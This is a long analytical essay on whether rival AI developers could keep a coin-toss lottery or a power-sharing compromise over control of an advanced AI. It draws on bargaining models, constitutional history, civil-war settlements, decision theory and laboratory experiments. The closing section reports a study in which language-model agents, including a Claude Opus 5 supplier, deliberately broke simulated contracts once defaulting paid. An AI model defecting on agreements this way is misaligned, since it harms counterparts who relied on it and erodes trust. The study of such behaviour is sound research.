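Elections on their own have a weaker record. Bidner and colleagues found that regimes since 1945 that held competitive elections without including the wider population in politics lasted nine years on average, compared with 24 for representative democracies. Countries emerging from civil war may be the closest parallel to armed principals, because the losing side may still have its weapons. According to *How to make democracy self-enforcing after civil war*, the record of electoral democracy as an alternative to civil conflict is "decidedly mixed".

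### A term in control of advanced AI

If a lottery awards control of an AI permanently, the loser has no later chance to win and so still needs the full floor. Przeworski's argument about residual control also counts against such a lottery, because the winner becomes the permanent ruler that his coin toss was meant to prevent.

A and B could agree to take turns instead, but control of an AI is harder to hand back than a presidency. If A releases the shared system in its first term, the next toss will matter little. Even if A releases nothing, it could keep a copy of the weights when its term ends. The agreement would have to forbid both, and a ban on release would deprive A of most of what it hoped to win.

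A's growing strength is a greater danger. During its term, A could use the system to design a successor, find weaknesses in B's software or earn money for more chips. Any of these might push A's chance of winning a fight above 0.625. Nobody has measured how quickly sole use of the shared system would change the odds. The short leads at the frontier so far are little reassurance, because they were between models of similar strength.

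Shorter terms would help, since they raise *D* and give A less time to pull ahead. Terms could not be very short, though, if each handover took weeks or months. The developers might also build the AI to run the next draw even if its current holder objected, but the agreement would then depend on the AI's design rather than on the parties' own incentives.

According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, the economist Thomas Schelling proposed creating repetition by dividing a single issue into consecutive parts, so that each side has something to lose by cheating early. The Academy gives the example of the black hamlet, a reef fish that produces both eggs and sperm. Mating pairs take turns laying a few eggs at a time, because if one fish laid all its eggs at once, its partner might leave without laying any.

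A and B could similarly toss for one use of the system at a time, starting with the uses that give the winner little military or commercial advantage. B would have reason to accept an early loss while valuable tosses remained. That incentive weakens as the last toss approaches, and it disappears if an early winner gains enough strength to take the rest.

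## The case that a compromise holds better

A lottery that gives everything to the winner leaves the loser with less than it could expect from a fight. A compromise avoids this because neither party is left with nothing. Suppose A and B split control of the joint system equally, and each values its half at 0.5 and a fight at 0.4. Each then does better by keeping its half than by risking it in a fight, both on the day they sign and a year later, unless something changes.

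A draw with floors of 0.4 also passes the compliance test, but it leaves the loser indifferent between complying and fighting, so a small rise in its confidence could lead it to fight. An equal split leaves both sides 0.1 better off than fighting, so a small overestimate of its chances would not lead either side to fight. With *d* = 0.2, a party holding a share *x* complies unless its chance of winning exceeds *x*/0.8.

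| Arrangement | Smallest share | Its holder fights if its chance of winning is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 0 | 0 |
| Draw between 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Draw between 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Equal split | 0.5 | 0.625 |

Whatever the parties leave to chance comes out of this safety margin.

The same reasoning applies when the parties are unequal in strength. Baliga and Sjöström show that if both sides know the balance of power and neither gains by striking first, a division in proportion to strength needs no treaty to enforce it. If A had a 70% chance of winning, A would get 0.7 from such a division and expect 0.56 from a fight, while B would get 0.3 and expect 0.24.

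### Limiting what a party can lose

The political scientist Barry Weingast has long made a similar argument about constitutions. In *Constitutional Stability and the Role of Countermajoritarian Rules*, Rodriguez and Weingast (2025) argue that all successful constitutions limit the stakes of power. Powerful groups that feel threatened by the party in office are likely to support action outside the constitution, such as a coup or secession. Rules that protect these groups from the majority make a constitution less democratic but may help it last longer.

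Weingast's main example is the United States before the Civil War. For decades, politicians kept the number of free and slave states roughly equal, which let slaveholders block hostile laws in the Senate. *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* (Mittal and Weingast, 2013) concludes that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800 except on slavery. According to Weingast's *American Civil War Project*, this balance had failed by 1860, and slaveholders saw Lincoln's party as a direct threat to their economy. Eleven of the 15 slaveholding states seceded rather than accept the election result.

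A and B could limit the stakes by agreeing that neither may use the shared system against the other's business or cut off the other's access. They would also need rules whose violation is easy to recognise. *Creating a Self-Stabilizing Constitution* (Jacobi, Mittal and Weingast, 2015) argues that a constitution should give citizens focal points, or shared markers of when officials have overstepped, so that they can resist together. A fixed cap on each side's computing time would serve this purpose better than a promise of fair use, particularly if employees or governments might take the victim's side.

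Weingast's argument supports a lottery with a generous floor almost as well as it supports a compromise. An election under a limited constitution still has a winner and a loser, but the constitution limits how much the loser can lose. The historical evidence is also hard to interpret, because even if every constitution that lasted had limited the stakes, many that failed may have limited them too. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) estimates that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within 16 years.

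Protections can also cause trouble later. Helmke and Paine (2022) argue that rules designed to win a minority's loyalty may outlast the problem they solved, and that the people who benefit from them can use them against others. If a particular security risk was the reason B received a veto over releasing the AI, B might still use the veto to extract concessions from A years after engineers fixed the problem.

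### Giving each side what it values most

An equal split can give each side more than half of what it wants. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (2013), the essayist Brian Tomasik imagines two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with broad abilities comparable to a person's. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems as they are, including the animal suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering drastically, even if this means eliminating most wild habitats. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

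The two sides could instead remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least, such as insects that larger animals do not depend on. They would keep some members of every species and perhaps replace others with robots or simulations that do not suffer. Tomasik suggests that the ecologists might value this at about 60% of a complete victory. Each side would get 60% for certain instead of an expected 50%.

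A and B might find a similar bargain. Suppose A mostly wants the public to have a useful assistant, and B mostly wants to keep the system's hacking abilities away from criminals. They could release a version without those abilities and let B use the full version to repair software. If each side valued this bargain at 0.6, neither would prefer to fight unless its chance of winning was above 0.75.

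The gain depends on each side caring about some parts of the prize much more than others. Tomasik makes an exception for agents with increasing returns, who value a second half of the resources more than the first. If such an agent values a share at its square, half of the prize is worth a quarter of the whole, so it prefers an even chance of getting everything. In the running example, this party would value half of the control at 0.25 and would rather fight, which is worth 0.4 to it. It would need a share of about 0.63 to comply, and two such parties cannot both have that much. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare.

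Forethought considers cautious parties, for whom a compromise is much more attractive. In its example, the United States and China each have an even chance of a decisive strategic advantage. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser would have one. Both care about the order of magnitude of their resources, so Forethought measures value by the base-10 logarithm:

0.5 × log 10,000 + 0.5 × log 1 = 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

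A guaranteed 100 units has the same value as the gamble, since log 100 = 2. An equal split would give each country 5,000 units, 50 times as much. Each would prefer the split to the gamble unless its chance of winning exceeded about 92%. Forethought also shows that if both sides update their estimates rationally, the expected gain from a deal can only shrink as they wait to learn who is ahead, so they should negotiate early.

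Governments may also refuse trades that appear to benefit them. Tomasik notes that offering money for something people hold sacred can make them less willing to compromise, although they may give it up for something else they hold sacred. A government that saw control of AI as a matter of national survival might reject payment but accept a rival's recognition of its borders.

Tomasik also asks why people don't compromise more often if it benefits them so much. In 2008, the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that charities on opposite sides of the gun-control debate redirect some of the money they spend against each other to a cause both support. Tomasik had not heard of any organisation that arranges this. This may be because each side believes its own dollars accomplish more than its opponent's, much as A and B might each overrate their chances in a fight. Despite such obstacles, Forethought's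 *Convergence and Compromise* describes some form of trade or compromise as the most likely route to a very good future.

### Growing in step

Early agreement would not stop a country from breaking the deal once it became strong enough to take everything. One of Forethought's proposals is for the United States and China to grow in proportion, so that the balance between them stays roughly where it was when they signed. If either grew too fast or took more than its share, the other would retaliate. Three conditions have to hold:

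- Each side can observe the other's resources and strategic capabilities well enough.
- Growth stays balanced enough that no single violation is decisive.
- Both sides are patient enough to care about future cooperation.

The running example shows how these conditions work together. Suppose that control of the AI is worth 1 in each period and that A and B normally take 0.5 each. If A takes an extra 0.1 for one period, B fights in the next, and A then expects an average of 0.4 per period instead of 0.5. As before, let *D* be the weight a party gives to the next period. Cheating does not pay if

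0.1 ≤ 0.1*D*/(1 − *D*)

so *D* must be at least 0.5. If A could take the whole system for one period, it would gain an extra 0.5, and *D* would have to be at least 0.83.

Poor monitoring makes cheating more tempting. If B took five periods to notice that A was taking an extra 0.1, *D* would have to be at least 0.87. If the extra computing time raised A's chance of winning a fight above 0.625, A would expect more than 0.5 per period even after B retaliated, so the threat of retaliation wouldn't deter A, however patient it was.

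As with a skipped toss, B might rather return to the old terms than fight over a single theft of 0.1. A smaller penalty, such as taking computing time back from A, would be more credible. B would have to take back more than it lost, because A discounts later penalties. With *D* = 0.8, the penalty for a theft of 0.1 must be at least 0.125 in the next period.

Forethought compares its scheme to the SALT and START treaties, which limited American and Soviet nuclear arsenals and relied on satellites and on-site inspections to verify compliance. The two countries also signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other. AI powers might similarly preserve ways to disable each other's systems. Each would then need a much larger lead before it could safely break the deal. Forethought cites Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal by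 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, as one version of this idea.

Forethought warns that the arrangement may be too fragile, because a country might secretly build up the technology it needs to break away. An improvement to a training method can sit in a file on one company's computers, so it is harder to detect than a missile silo, which is visible from space. A developer could also honour a cap on chips and still pull ahead by using its chips better.

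Patience can also make war more attractive, contrary to Forethought's third condition. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a war permanently eliminates the loser, so a patient party may accept a one-time loss to win. Suppose A has a 51% chance of winning and a war deprives it of only a fifth of one period's control. Fighting gains A an average of 0.01 in every later period, which outweighs the loss once *D* exceeds 0.95. If a war instead permanently destroyed a fifth of the AI's value, as in the running example, A would need a chance above 62.5% however patient it was. Lost time and wrecked hardware are closer to one-time losses, so a compromise between very patient developers may be less secure than the running example suggests.

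### When one side becomes stronger

Even if neither side cheats, one may find better engineers or make a discovery. Powell regards large, rapid shifts in power as the central danger to peaceful agreements. He considers two parties who divide a stream of benefits but cannot make binding promises about later divisions. Either can fight to secure its expected share, but fighting destroys part of the stream.

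Suppose B expects A to become stronger next period. To keep B from attacking now, A must offer B at least as much as B could get from a fight. A can give up everything it has this period, but it cannot credibly promise to accept less in later periods than it could then win by force. If A's best credible offer is worth less to B than fighting now, B attacks before A becomes stronger.

Powell turns this into a general condition: bargaining fails when the increase in the rising side's fighting payoff from one period to the next is greater than the surplus from peace. The surplus is whatever remains after each side receives what it could get by fighting. For very patient parties, if *s* is the rise in A's chance of winning, the condition is

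*s*(1 − *d*) > *d*

In the running example, the surplus is 0.2, so the condition becomes 0.8*s* > 0.2, or *s* > 0.25.

A would want better terms before then. An equal split prevents a fight only until A's chance of winning passes 0.625, after which B has to offer A a larger share.

| A's expected chance of winning | Smallest share A will accept in place of a fight | Left for B | B's best response |
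|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.5 under the equal split | Keep the split |
| 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.44 | Concede, since fighting now is worth 0.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.6 | 0.4 | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.36 | Attack before A becomes stronger |

A compromise can therefore fail without a war. At 0.7, B gives up part of its half without fighting. Above 0.75, B expects to lose so much that it attacks first. A would rather keep the old terms than face an attack, but it cannot persuade B that it will still want those terms once A is stronger.

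These figures assume that B gives A only enough to prevent a fight. If A could also claim half of the surplus, B would get less than 0.4 whenever A's chance rose by more than 0.125. Powell similarly finds that a party with more bargaining power can tolerate larger unfavourable shifts. Patient parties could therefore tolerate a rise of at most 0.25, and they might fight over a smaller one.

Less patient parties can tolerate a larger expected rise in A's chance, because A can offer B everything until the shift happens. With *D* = 0.9, a preventive attack becomes certain only when the expected rise exceeds about 0.33. Gradual change is also safer than sudden change. With *D* = 0.95, B would attack if it expected A's chance to jump from 0.5 to 0.9. If the same rise took eight equal steps, A and B could avoid a fight by giving B more of the benefits early on.

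The outcome depends heavily on how destructive a fight would be. If *d* = 0.5, even a party certain to win would get only half of the original prize. An equal split already gives it that much, so no shift in power would make breaking the split worthwhile. B would also have no reason to attack early, because A could never gain more than 0.5 by force.

Parties could try to raise *d* by making themselves dependent on each other. Forethought suggests that rival powers merge overlapping functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. A could run the joint system's chips while B maintained the software that keeps them working. This would discourage both from fighting only if neither could quickly replace the other's work. If A were very strong, it might also win so fast that it destroyed almost nothing, which would lower *d* when B most needed it to be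 high.

Surprise attacks can break a compromise even when neither side is growing. Waiting gives the other side a chance to strike first, which Powell treats as another shift in power. Suppose that attacking first raises either side's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. Its expected payoff is then 0.52, slightly more than the half it gets from the compromise. A cyberattack that disabled most of a rival's computers without warning would be especially dangerous. A and B could reduce the temptation to strike first by keeping backups where the other cannot reach them.

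### Shares that add strength

Some compromises themselves shift power. Giving B half of the AI's computing time also gives B a better tool for designing its next model. Baliga and Sjöström call the resulting problem "Ethelred's trap", after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave, but they came back for more.

In their example, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and B's chance of winning is 0.5 plus 0.4 times its share of the prize. If B starts with a tenth of the prize, its chance is 0.54. A expects 0.36 from fighting, so it will concede up to 0.64. But each concession makes B stronger, and B will stay peaceful only if its share reaches about 0.67, so no division satisfies both.

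Small concessions may avoid the trap if the parties can make short-term deals. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain repeatedly over territory that affects their strength. They never fight if small concessions cause only small changes in the balance of power. But gaining a mountain pass might improve one side's odds all at once. In Powell's version of the model, with *d* = 0.2, a sudden change of more than 0.25 leads patient parties to war if the side making concessions has the bargaining power. If the side demanding concessions has the bargaining power, a smaller change can lead to war.

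How suddenly a compromise shifts power depends on the kind of access to the AI system it shares. A and B can divide computing time by the hour and watch what happens after each change. But a copy of the model weights gives B most of the system's capability at once, and A cannot take it back. A compromise that shared the system's output, or kept the weights under joint control, would create less risk of a sudden shift than one that gave B a copy.

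### Keeping a compromise going

A lottery may be over once the winner takes control, but A and B must keep a compromise going for as long as both remain strong, so small annual risks add up. If democratic constitutions failed at a constant rate, a half-life of 16 years would mean that about 4% failed each year and only about one in nine lasted 50 years.

Tomasik doubts that a perfect compromise agreed at the outset would last forever. He considers a case in which humans, before sending out self-replicating probes, either give each faction its own region of the universe or agree on a single set of values for the probes to spread. But AI systems that kept learning for billions of years might not preserve those values, and distant civilisations could eventually come into conflict.

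The compromise can be a good choice even if it might fail. Suppose that A and B give next year's benefits 0.95 of the weight they give this year's, and that their deal has a 4% chance each year of collapsing into a fight on even terms. The deal is then worth about 0.46 to each, more than the 0.4 each would expect from fighting immediately. This argument fails if one side expects to be much weaker by the time the deal collapses.

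A and B could also agree for a limited period. Forethought suggests that an initial deal cover only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years. It points to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would become. But the stronger party can demand better terms when the deal expires. If both expect this, they may start racing for the strongest position well before the end date, and the agreement could break down.

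Peace also costs money if each side must stay strong enough to deter the other. Powell notes that most formal models of war include the cost of fighting but not the cost of arming, though he cites work by the political scientist Branislav Slantchev as a recent exception. A party may attack because victory would let it stop spending on deterrence. In 1953, President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely could drive the United States to war or to "some form of dictatorial government".

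Powell shows that if the parties are patient, at least one side prefers war when their combined spending on deterrence in each period exceeds the fraction that a fight would destroy. In the running example, if each side spends 0.05 per period, it keeps 0.45 and prefers peace. If each spends 0.12, it keeps 0.38 and prefers to fight, which is worth 0.4 to it if the winner can stop spending. The most each side can spend before war becomes preferable is 0.1, a fifth of its share under the equal split. This limit is lower if attacking has an advantage over defending.

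The United States and the Soviet Union paid for deterrence for decades without fighting each other directly, and arms-control treaties helped limit the expense. A lottery may not avoid this expense either. If B accepts a floor of 0.4 because it could otherwise fight, it has to remain able to fight, and any money it spends on that brings its payoff below 0.4. A winner-takes-all lottery would save the expense only if the loser could safely disarm.

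### Settlements after civil wars

Civil wars provide evidence on whether armed rivals keep agreements to share power. In *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997), the political scientist Barbara Walter reported that 55% of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended in negotiated settlements, compared with only 20% of civil wars. She attributed the difference to what happens after the parties sign. Baliga and Sjöström quote her point that enemies in a civil war "cannot retain separate, independent armed forces" if they settle. A rebel group that disarms suffers the kind of sudden loss of power that Powell describes, and the government may then break its promises.

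Walter concluded that an outside power usually has to guarantee the rebels' safety while they disarm. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), the political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie studied 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, and recorded whether each agreement shared political, territorial, military or economic power. Peace was more likely to last when an agreement shared more of these kinds of power.

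Carrying out a promise to share power may matter more than making it. *From Words to Deeds* (2008), by Anna Jarstad and Desirée Nilsson, examined how parties implemented peace agreements signed between 1989 and 2004. Peace was more likely to last where they had carried out the military and territorial provisions, but there was no such effect for sharing political office. One explanation is that integrating an army or giving up territory requires a large sacrifice, so it shows that a party intends to keep the peace. If the same is true of AI developers, joint control of the weights and data centres would reassure B more than a seat on A's board.

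These comparisons do not establish that power-sharing caused peace to last. Parties already tired of fighting may find it easier both to agree on detailed terms and to keep them. Outside intervention can also look less effective than it is when outsiders intervene in the hardest conflicts. In *Does Peacekeeping Keep Peace?* (2004), Virginia Page Fortna first studied where peacekeepers went, then controlled for factors that make peace harder to maintain, and still found that peacekeepers made peace last longer. Her result supports outside guarantees more directly than any particular division of power.

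A and B could each keep their own laboratory while sharing the joint system, so neither would have to disarm. In this respect they are more like two states than a government and a rebel group. They would be closer to the sides in a civil war if the compromise required B to shut down its frontier research or hand over its chips.

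## The case that losers will keep their word

A floor, a later toss or a guaranteed share gives B something to lose by fighting. Some philosophers and decision theorists think a rational party may not need any of these to keep its word. B agreed to the coin toss because it valued an even chance of control more than a fight, and they argue that it should carry out that plan even after losing the toss.

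### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this position in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). He considered people whose best plan includes a later step that they will not want to take. A *myopic* chooser adopts the plan and abandons it on reaching that step. A *sophisticated* chooser foresees this and considers only plans that they will still want to finish. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and carries it out.

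Suppose A and B are alike and know it. If both are sophisticated, they skip the lottery and fight, and each expects 0.4. If both are myopic, they toss the coin and then fight anyway, so each still expects 0.4. If both are resolute, the loser of the toss stands down, so each expects 0.5 before the toss. McClennen saw gains like this as a reason to regard resolute choice as rational.

A resolute party does badly against one that breaks its word. If A would accept a loss and B would not, A's expected payoff from the lottery is only 0.2 and B's is 0.7, because A gets 0 when it loses and has to fight when it wins.

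David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) deals with this danger by making cooperation conditional. His *constrained maximiser* keeps an agreement if it expects the other side to do the same and expects to gain from the arrangement. A *straightforward maximiser* breaks an agreement whenever it would gain more by doing so. Gauthier argued that constrained maximisers do better overall, because they can enter agreements that others would refuse to make with a known cheat.

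### Machina's mother

In 1989, the economist Mark Machina gave the example of a mother who has one treat to give to either her daughter Abigail or her son Benjamin. She does not mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than pick one. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin then argues that his mother should toss again, because she prefers a toss to giving Abigail the treat outright.

If the mother looks only at what can still happen, Benjamin seems to be right, because she again faces a choice between giving Abigail the treat and tossing a coin for it. But the same argument would work after every later toss, so nobody would ever get the treat. Machina thought a sensible mother would tell Benjamin that he had already had his chance, because a risk that someone has already taken still matters to what should happen next.

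The example is hard to explain with standard decision theory, which values a gamble at the average value of its outcomes. If the mother values the two outcomes equally, a toss between them should be worth the same to her as either one. Her preference for the toss makes sense only if she also cares about how the winner is chosen.

After losing the toss for control, B is in Benjamin's position, except that B can fight A for control, while Benjamin cannot take the treat from his mother. B would also give up an expected 0.4 by sticking to the result, whereas the mother gives up nothing.

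B might still comply if it cared about fair procedures as she does. Losing a fair toss might then be worth 0.4 to B, while A simply taking control would be worth nothing. In that case B passes the ordinary compliance test, and the argument needs no special theory of rationality. If B places no value on fairness, the example gives it no reason to comply.

### Updateless decision theory

A more radical version of the argument comes from *updateless decision theory*, which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent follows whichever policy, covering every situation it might face, looked best before it learned anything, rather than choosing the best action given what it has learned.

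Vladimir Nesov's *counterfactual mugging*, from the same year, shows how far this can go. A reliable predictor tells you that it tossed a fair coin, which landed tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin landed heads, it would have paid you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails. You know the coin landed tails, so paying now simply costs you $100. Before the toss, though, a policy of paying was worth

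0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

An updateless agent pays.

B's situation after losing the toss is similar only if A behaves like the predictor. B's willingness to accept a loss must affect what B gets when it wins. Suppose that when B wins, A hands over control only if it predicts that B would have accepted a loss, and otherwise fights. Let *a* be the chance that A predicts B's policy correctly. B's two policies are then worth

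Accept a loss: 0.5 × [*a* + 0.4(1 − *a*)] = 0.2 + 0.3*a*

Fight after a loss: 0.5 × [(1 − *a*) + 0.4*a*] + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 − 0.3*a*

Accepting a loss is the better policy if *a* is at least 5/6, or about 83%. With perfect prediction, accepting is worth 0.5 and fighting 0.4. If A can only guess (*a* is 50%), accepting is worth 0.35 and fighting 0.55. An updateless B would then fight after losing, because under its theory an agent follows the best policy even if it promised a different one.

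Updateless reasoning can also produce threats. B might adopt a policy of rejecting any lottery that gives it less than a 55% chance of winning, since A would rather accept a 45% chance than fight. If A adopted the same policy, they could never agree on a lottery.

### Whether the past should count

On the opposing view, which the compliance test reflects, a rational choice depends only on its future consequences. Nothing B does after losing can improve the chance of winning it had before the toss. The earlier plan may explain why B signed, but on this view it gives B no reason to accept 0.

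An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes the objection clearer. An armed robber threatens a man to make him open a safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, B may benefit from being the kind of party that accepts losses, even if accepting this particular loss is a mistake.

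Gauthier answered that if a disposition is rational to have, acting on it is rational too. The dispute is therefore about whether to judge each act separately or the disposition behind it. McClennen and Gauthier can point out that parties who judge each act separately end up with 0.4 instead of 0.5. Their critics can reply that this shows only that such parties would benefit from a way to bind themselves.

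A further difficulty is that A and B are organisations. A person who makes a resolution has to carry it out themselves, but an organisation's leaders can change in between. B's directors might sign the agreement and leave before the draw, or its investors might replace them after a loss. A government could change hands at an election. New leaders might feel bound by an old promise, but they would not be carrying out a plan they chose themselves.

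### Whether the other side can tell

Even if B is resolute, A has to know it. Suppose A would accept a loss itself and thinks there is a probability *r* that B would too. A expects to win half the time, after which B either stands down or fights. A's expected payoff from signing is

0.5 × [*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*)] = 0.2 + 0.3*r*

This is at least 0.4 only if *r* is at least two thirds. If A is less confident than that, A does better to fight from the start, even if both parties would have kept their word.

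B's own incentives depend on how easily A can spot a cheat. Gauthier called people *translucent*, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not perfectly. Suppose A detects a B that plans to cheat with probability *t* and refuses to sign, which leads to a fight. If A misses the deception, B expects 0.7. Planning to cheat is then worth

0.4*t* + 0.7(1 − *t*) = 0.7 − 0.3*t*

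If A never mistakes an honest B for a cheat, honesty has an expected value of 0.5 for B. B then does at least as well by being honest as by cheating if A catches at least two thirds of cheats. If A wrongly rejects an honest B a fifth of the time, the expected value of honesty falls to 0.48, and A has to catch about 73% of cheats to deter cheating.

People who have worked together for years may be able to judge each other this well. It is harder to judge whether a rival laboratory or a foreign government would keep its word after losing a lottery for control of the world's most powerful AI, because neither has faced that choice before. Software agents that can read each other's code might judge each other better, but that method doesn't work on a board of directors.

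### An experiment with a toss that nobody enforces

In the laboratory, many people accept the result of a coin toss even when they could expect to gain by fighting. *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment close to the situation of A and B. In it, 198 students at an American university played in fixed pairs for 30 rounds. In each round, a pair could toss a computerised coin for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, the experiment's currency. After seeing the result, each player chose whether to accept it. If both accepted, the winner took the prize and the loser got nothing.

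If either refused, they went to a contest. Each player chose how much to spend, and a player's chance of winning was its share of the total spending. Neither player got back what it spent. In equilibrium each spends 25 and has an even chance of winning 100, so the contest is worth 25 to each. In the terms of the running example, each side has an even chance of winning a fight that destroys half the prize.

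A loser who cares only about money should therefore refuse the result and expect 25 instead of 0. In the last round, complying can't bring any later benefit, so the loser should certainly refuse. Both players can foresee this, which removes the reason to comply in the round before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, which leads to the prediction that no loser ever complies.

The researchers compared three versions of the game. In one, every pair had to see a toss before deciding whether to accept it. In another, there was a toss only if both players asked for one. The third was the same, except that a toss cost each player 5 francs.

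| Rounds 5 to 29 | Toss imposed | Toss chosen, free | Toss chosen, cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of pairs | 22 | 31 | 46 |
| Rounds with a toss | 100% | 71% | 26% |
| Losers who accepted the result | 58% | 61% | 78% |
| Tosses that both players accepted | 54% | 58% | 76% |
| Rounds that avoided a contest | 54% | 41% | 20% |
| Average payoff per player per round | 37.0 | 35.5 | 33.5 |

Most losers complied in all three versions. The difference between 58% and 61% is not statistically significant, so choosing the toss did not by itself make losers more willing to accept it. Losers who had paid for the toss were significantly more likely to comply. But so few pairs were willing to pay that the costly version had the most conflict overall.

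These percentages come from the 2013 working paper. The abstract of the 2015 journal article, *Commitment problems in conflict resolution*, describes the same pattern without figures.

Kimbrough and colleagues think the cost of the toss worked mainly as a signal. A player who pays 5 francs for a toss shows some willingness to accept the result, and players who intend to refuse have less reason to pay. They could not rule out that some losers complied to avoid wasting the fee. They found little evidence that losers complied out of fear that an angry winner would spend heavily in the contest. When a costly toss led to a contest, losers spent more than winners.

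A and B could try to copy the fee, for instance by each spending heavily on preparing for the handover before the draw. But in a one-time lottery, any fee large enough to deter a cheat would also deter an honest party. Against an honest partner, the lottery is worth 0.5 to an honest party and 0.7 to a cheat, compared with 0.4 from a fight. The honest party would therefore accept a fee of up to 0.1, and the cheat up to 0.3. The fee may have worked in the experiment because a cheat could exploit its partner only briefly, while two honest players could recover the fee over many rounds.

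Pairs also varied widely around these averages. When the toss was free, one pair asked for it in every round that the researchers analysed and never accepted the result. When it cost 5 francs, five pairs never used it, yet each pair earned a combined total of more than 90 francs a round, which is what a pair would have earned by tossing every time and always accepting the result. They did better because both players spent far less in the contest than the theory predicts. Rivals may sometimes find it easier to limit a fight than to agree on a lottery.

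### When one side is stronger

The players in that experiment were equally strong. *Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) studied unequal rivals in an experiment with 180 students, 88 of whom had the option of a coin toss. Once both players had agreed to the toss, the loser could not refuse the result. This experiment therefore shows who would enter a fair lottery, but it did not test whether losers would honour the result.

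In the more unequal version, each franc the stronger player spent counted four times as much as a franc from the weaker player. The stronger player could expect 64 francs from the contest and the weaker player 4. A fair toss was worth 50 francs to each, so the stronger player should always fight. In the other version, the stronger player's francs counted only one and a half times as much. The stronger player could then expect 36 francs from a contest, so both players should prefer the toss.

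| | Four times as strong | One and a half times as strong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted rate of conflict | 100% | 0% |
| Actual rate of conflict | 63% | 40% |
| Stronger player chose to fight | 60% | 33% |
| Weaker player chose to fight | 6% | 13% |

Conflict was more common between unequal players, and the stronger one usually started it. Even so, players with a large advantage agreed to a toss 40% of the time. Stronger players in the more unequal version became more likely to fight as the rounds went on.

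A toss with better odds for the stronger player could have satisfied both sides. At odds of 70 to 30, for instance, it would be worth 70 to the stronger player and 30 to the weaker, so both would prefer it to fighting. But if the toss were not binding, a stronger player that lost would have to choose between getting 0 by complying and 64 by fighting. Neither experiment tested how often such a player would comply.

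### What the experiments leave untested

Repetition may explain much of the compliance in the first experiment. Suppose a loser expects its partner to honour all later tosses if it complies now, and to fight in every later round if it does not. By complying, it gives up 25 in this round but gains 25 in each later one, because an honoured toss is worth 50 and a contest only 25. A selfish player with these expectations should therefore comply if at least two rounds remain after this one. So we cannot tell from the experiment whether people kept their word for its own sake or to protect a profitable arrangement.

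The last round would be the best guide to a one-time lottery, because the loser has no later rounds to protect. Kimbrough and colleagues left it out of their main analysis because players behaved differently as the game ended, so the main compliance rates all come from rounds in which the pair would meet again. They report that including other rounds did not change the overall pattern.

The stakes were also tiny. The prize was worth one dollar, so an honest loser gave up an expected 25 cents. In the experiment with unequal players, the prize was worth four dollars, but the researchers paid for only four rounds, picked at random. People who would give up 25 cents to keep the peace might not give up control of a powerful AI. But higher stakes could also make some parties more careful, particularly if a fight could ruin them.

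Students in a laboratory decide alone and anonymously, while B's leaders would have to answer to investors, employees and perhaps a government, any of whom might insist on fighting. But B's leaders would also have more to lose from publicly breaking a promise, since others might refuse to deal with them afterwards.

Winning a round did not make a student stronger in the next one, so the students could trust a partner for one round and see what happened. But if A won control of the shared system, B would have to decide quickly whether to trust A, because A might soon be too strong for B to challenge.

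With the payoffs in the running example, A needs to be at least two thirds sure that B will accept a loss. The students' compliance rates of 58% and 61% are below that threshold, while the 78% rate among losers who had paid for the toss is above it. A cannot infer from these rates how likely B is to comply, but they suggest that it is too pessimistic to assume every loser will fight.

### Whether AI agents keep agreements

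B would probably use its own AI agents to negotiate the deal and carry out its part of the handover. Researchers have begun to test whether such agents keep agreements that have come to work against their interests. In the experiments below, the agents faced a similar temptation to take the benefits of a deal and then break it, though none of the experiments involved a lottery for control.

In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had three language models act as customers or suppliers in a simulated business. In the main setting, a caterer delivered meals over 11 weeks that alternated between payment and production. Ingredient prices could change and deliveries could go missing. To test whether the models kept their contracts, the researchers gave them 180 ready-made contracts and paired them with a program that, much like Gauthier's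 constrained maximiser, complied for as long as its partner did.

The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90%, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. As suppliers, Claude Opus 5 broke the contract first in 42% of games, GPT-5.6 Sol in 29% and Gemini 3.6 Flash in 16%. The rule-following program, playing supplier under the same conditions, failed to meet its contract in 3%.

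In a case that closely resembles a lost bet, a Claude Opus 5 supplier delivered on schedule until the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. It then calculated that losing those payments was cheaper than completing the deliveries, and deliberately broke the contract. Sajja and colleagues cite resolute choice as one reason a rational agent would have kept delivering, since partners will agree to a contract only if they expect the agent to keep it.

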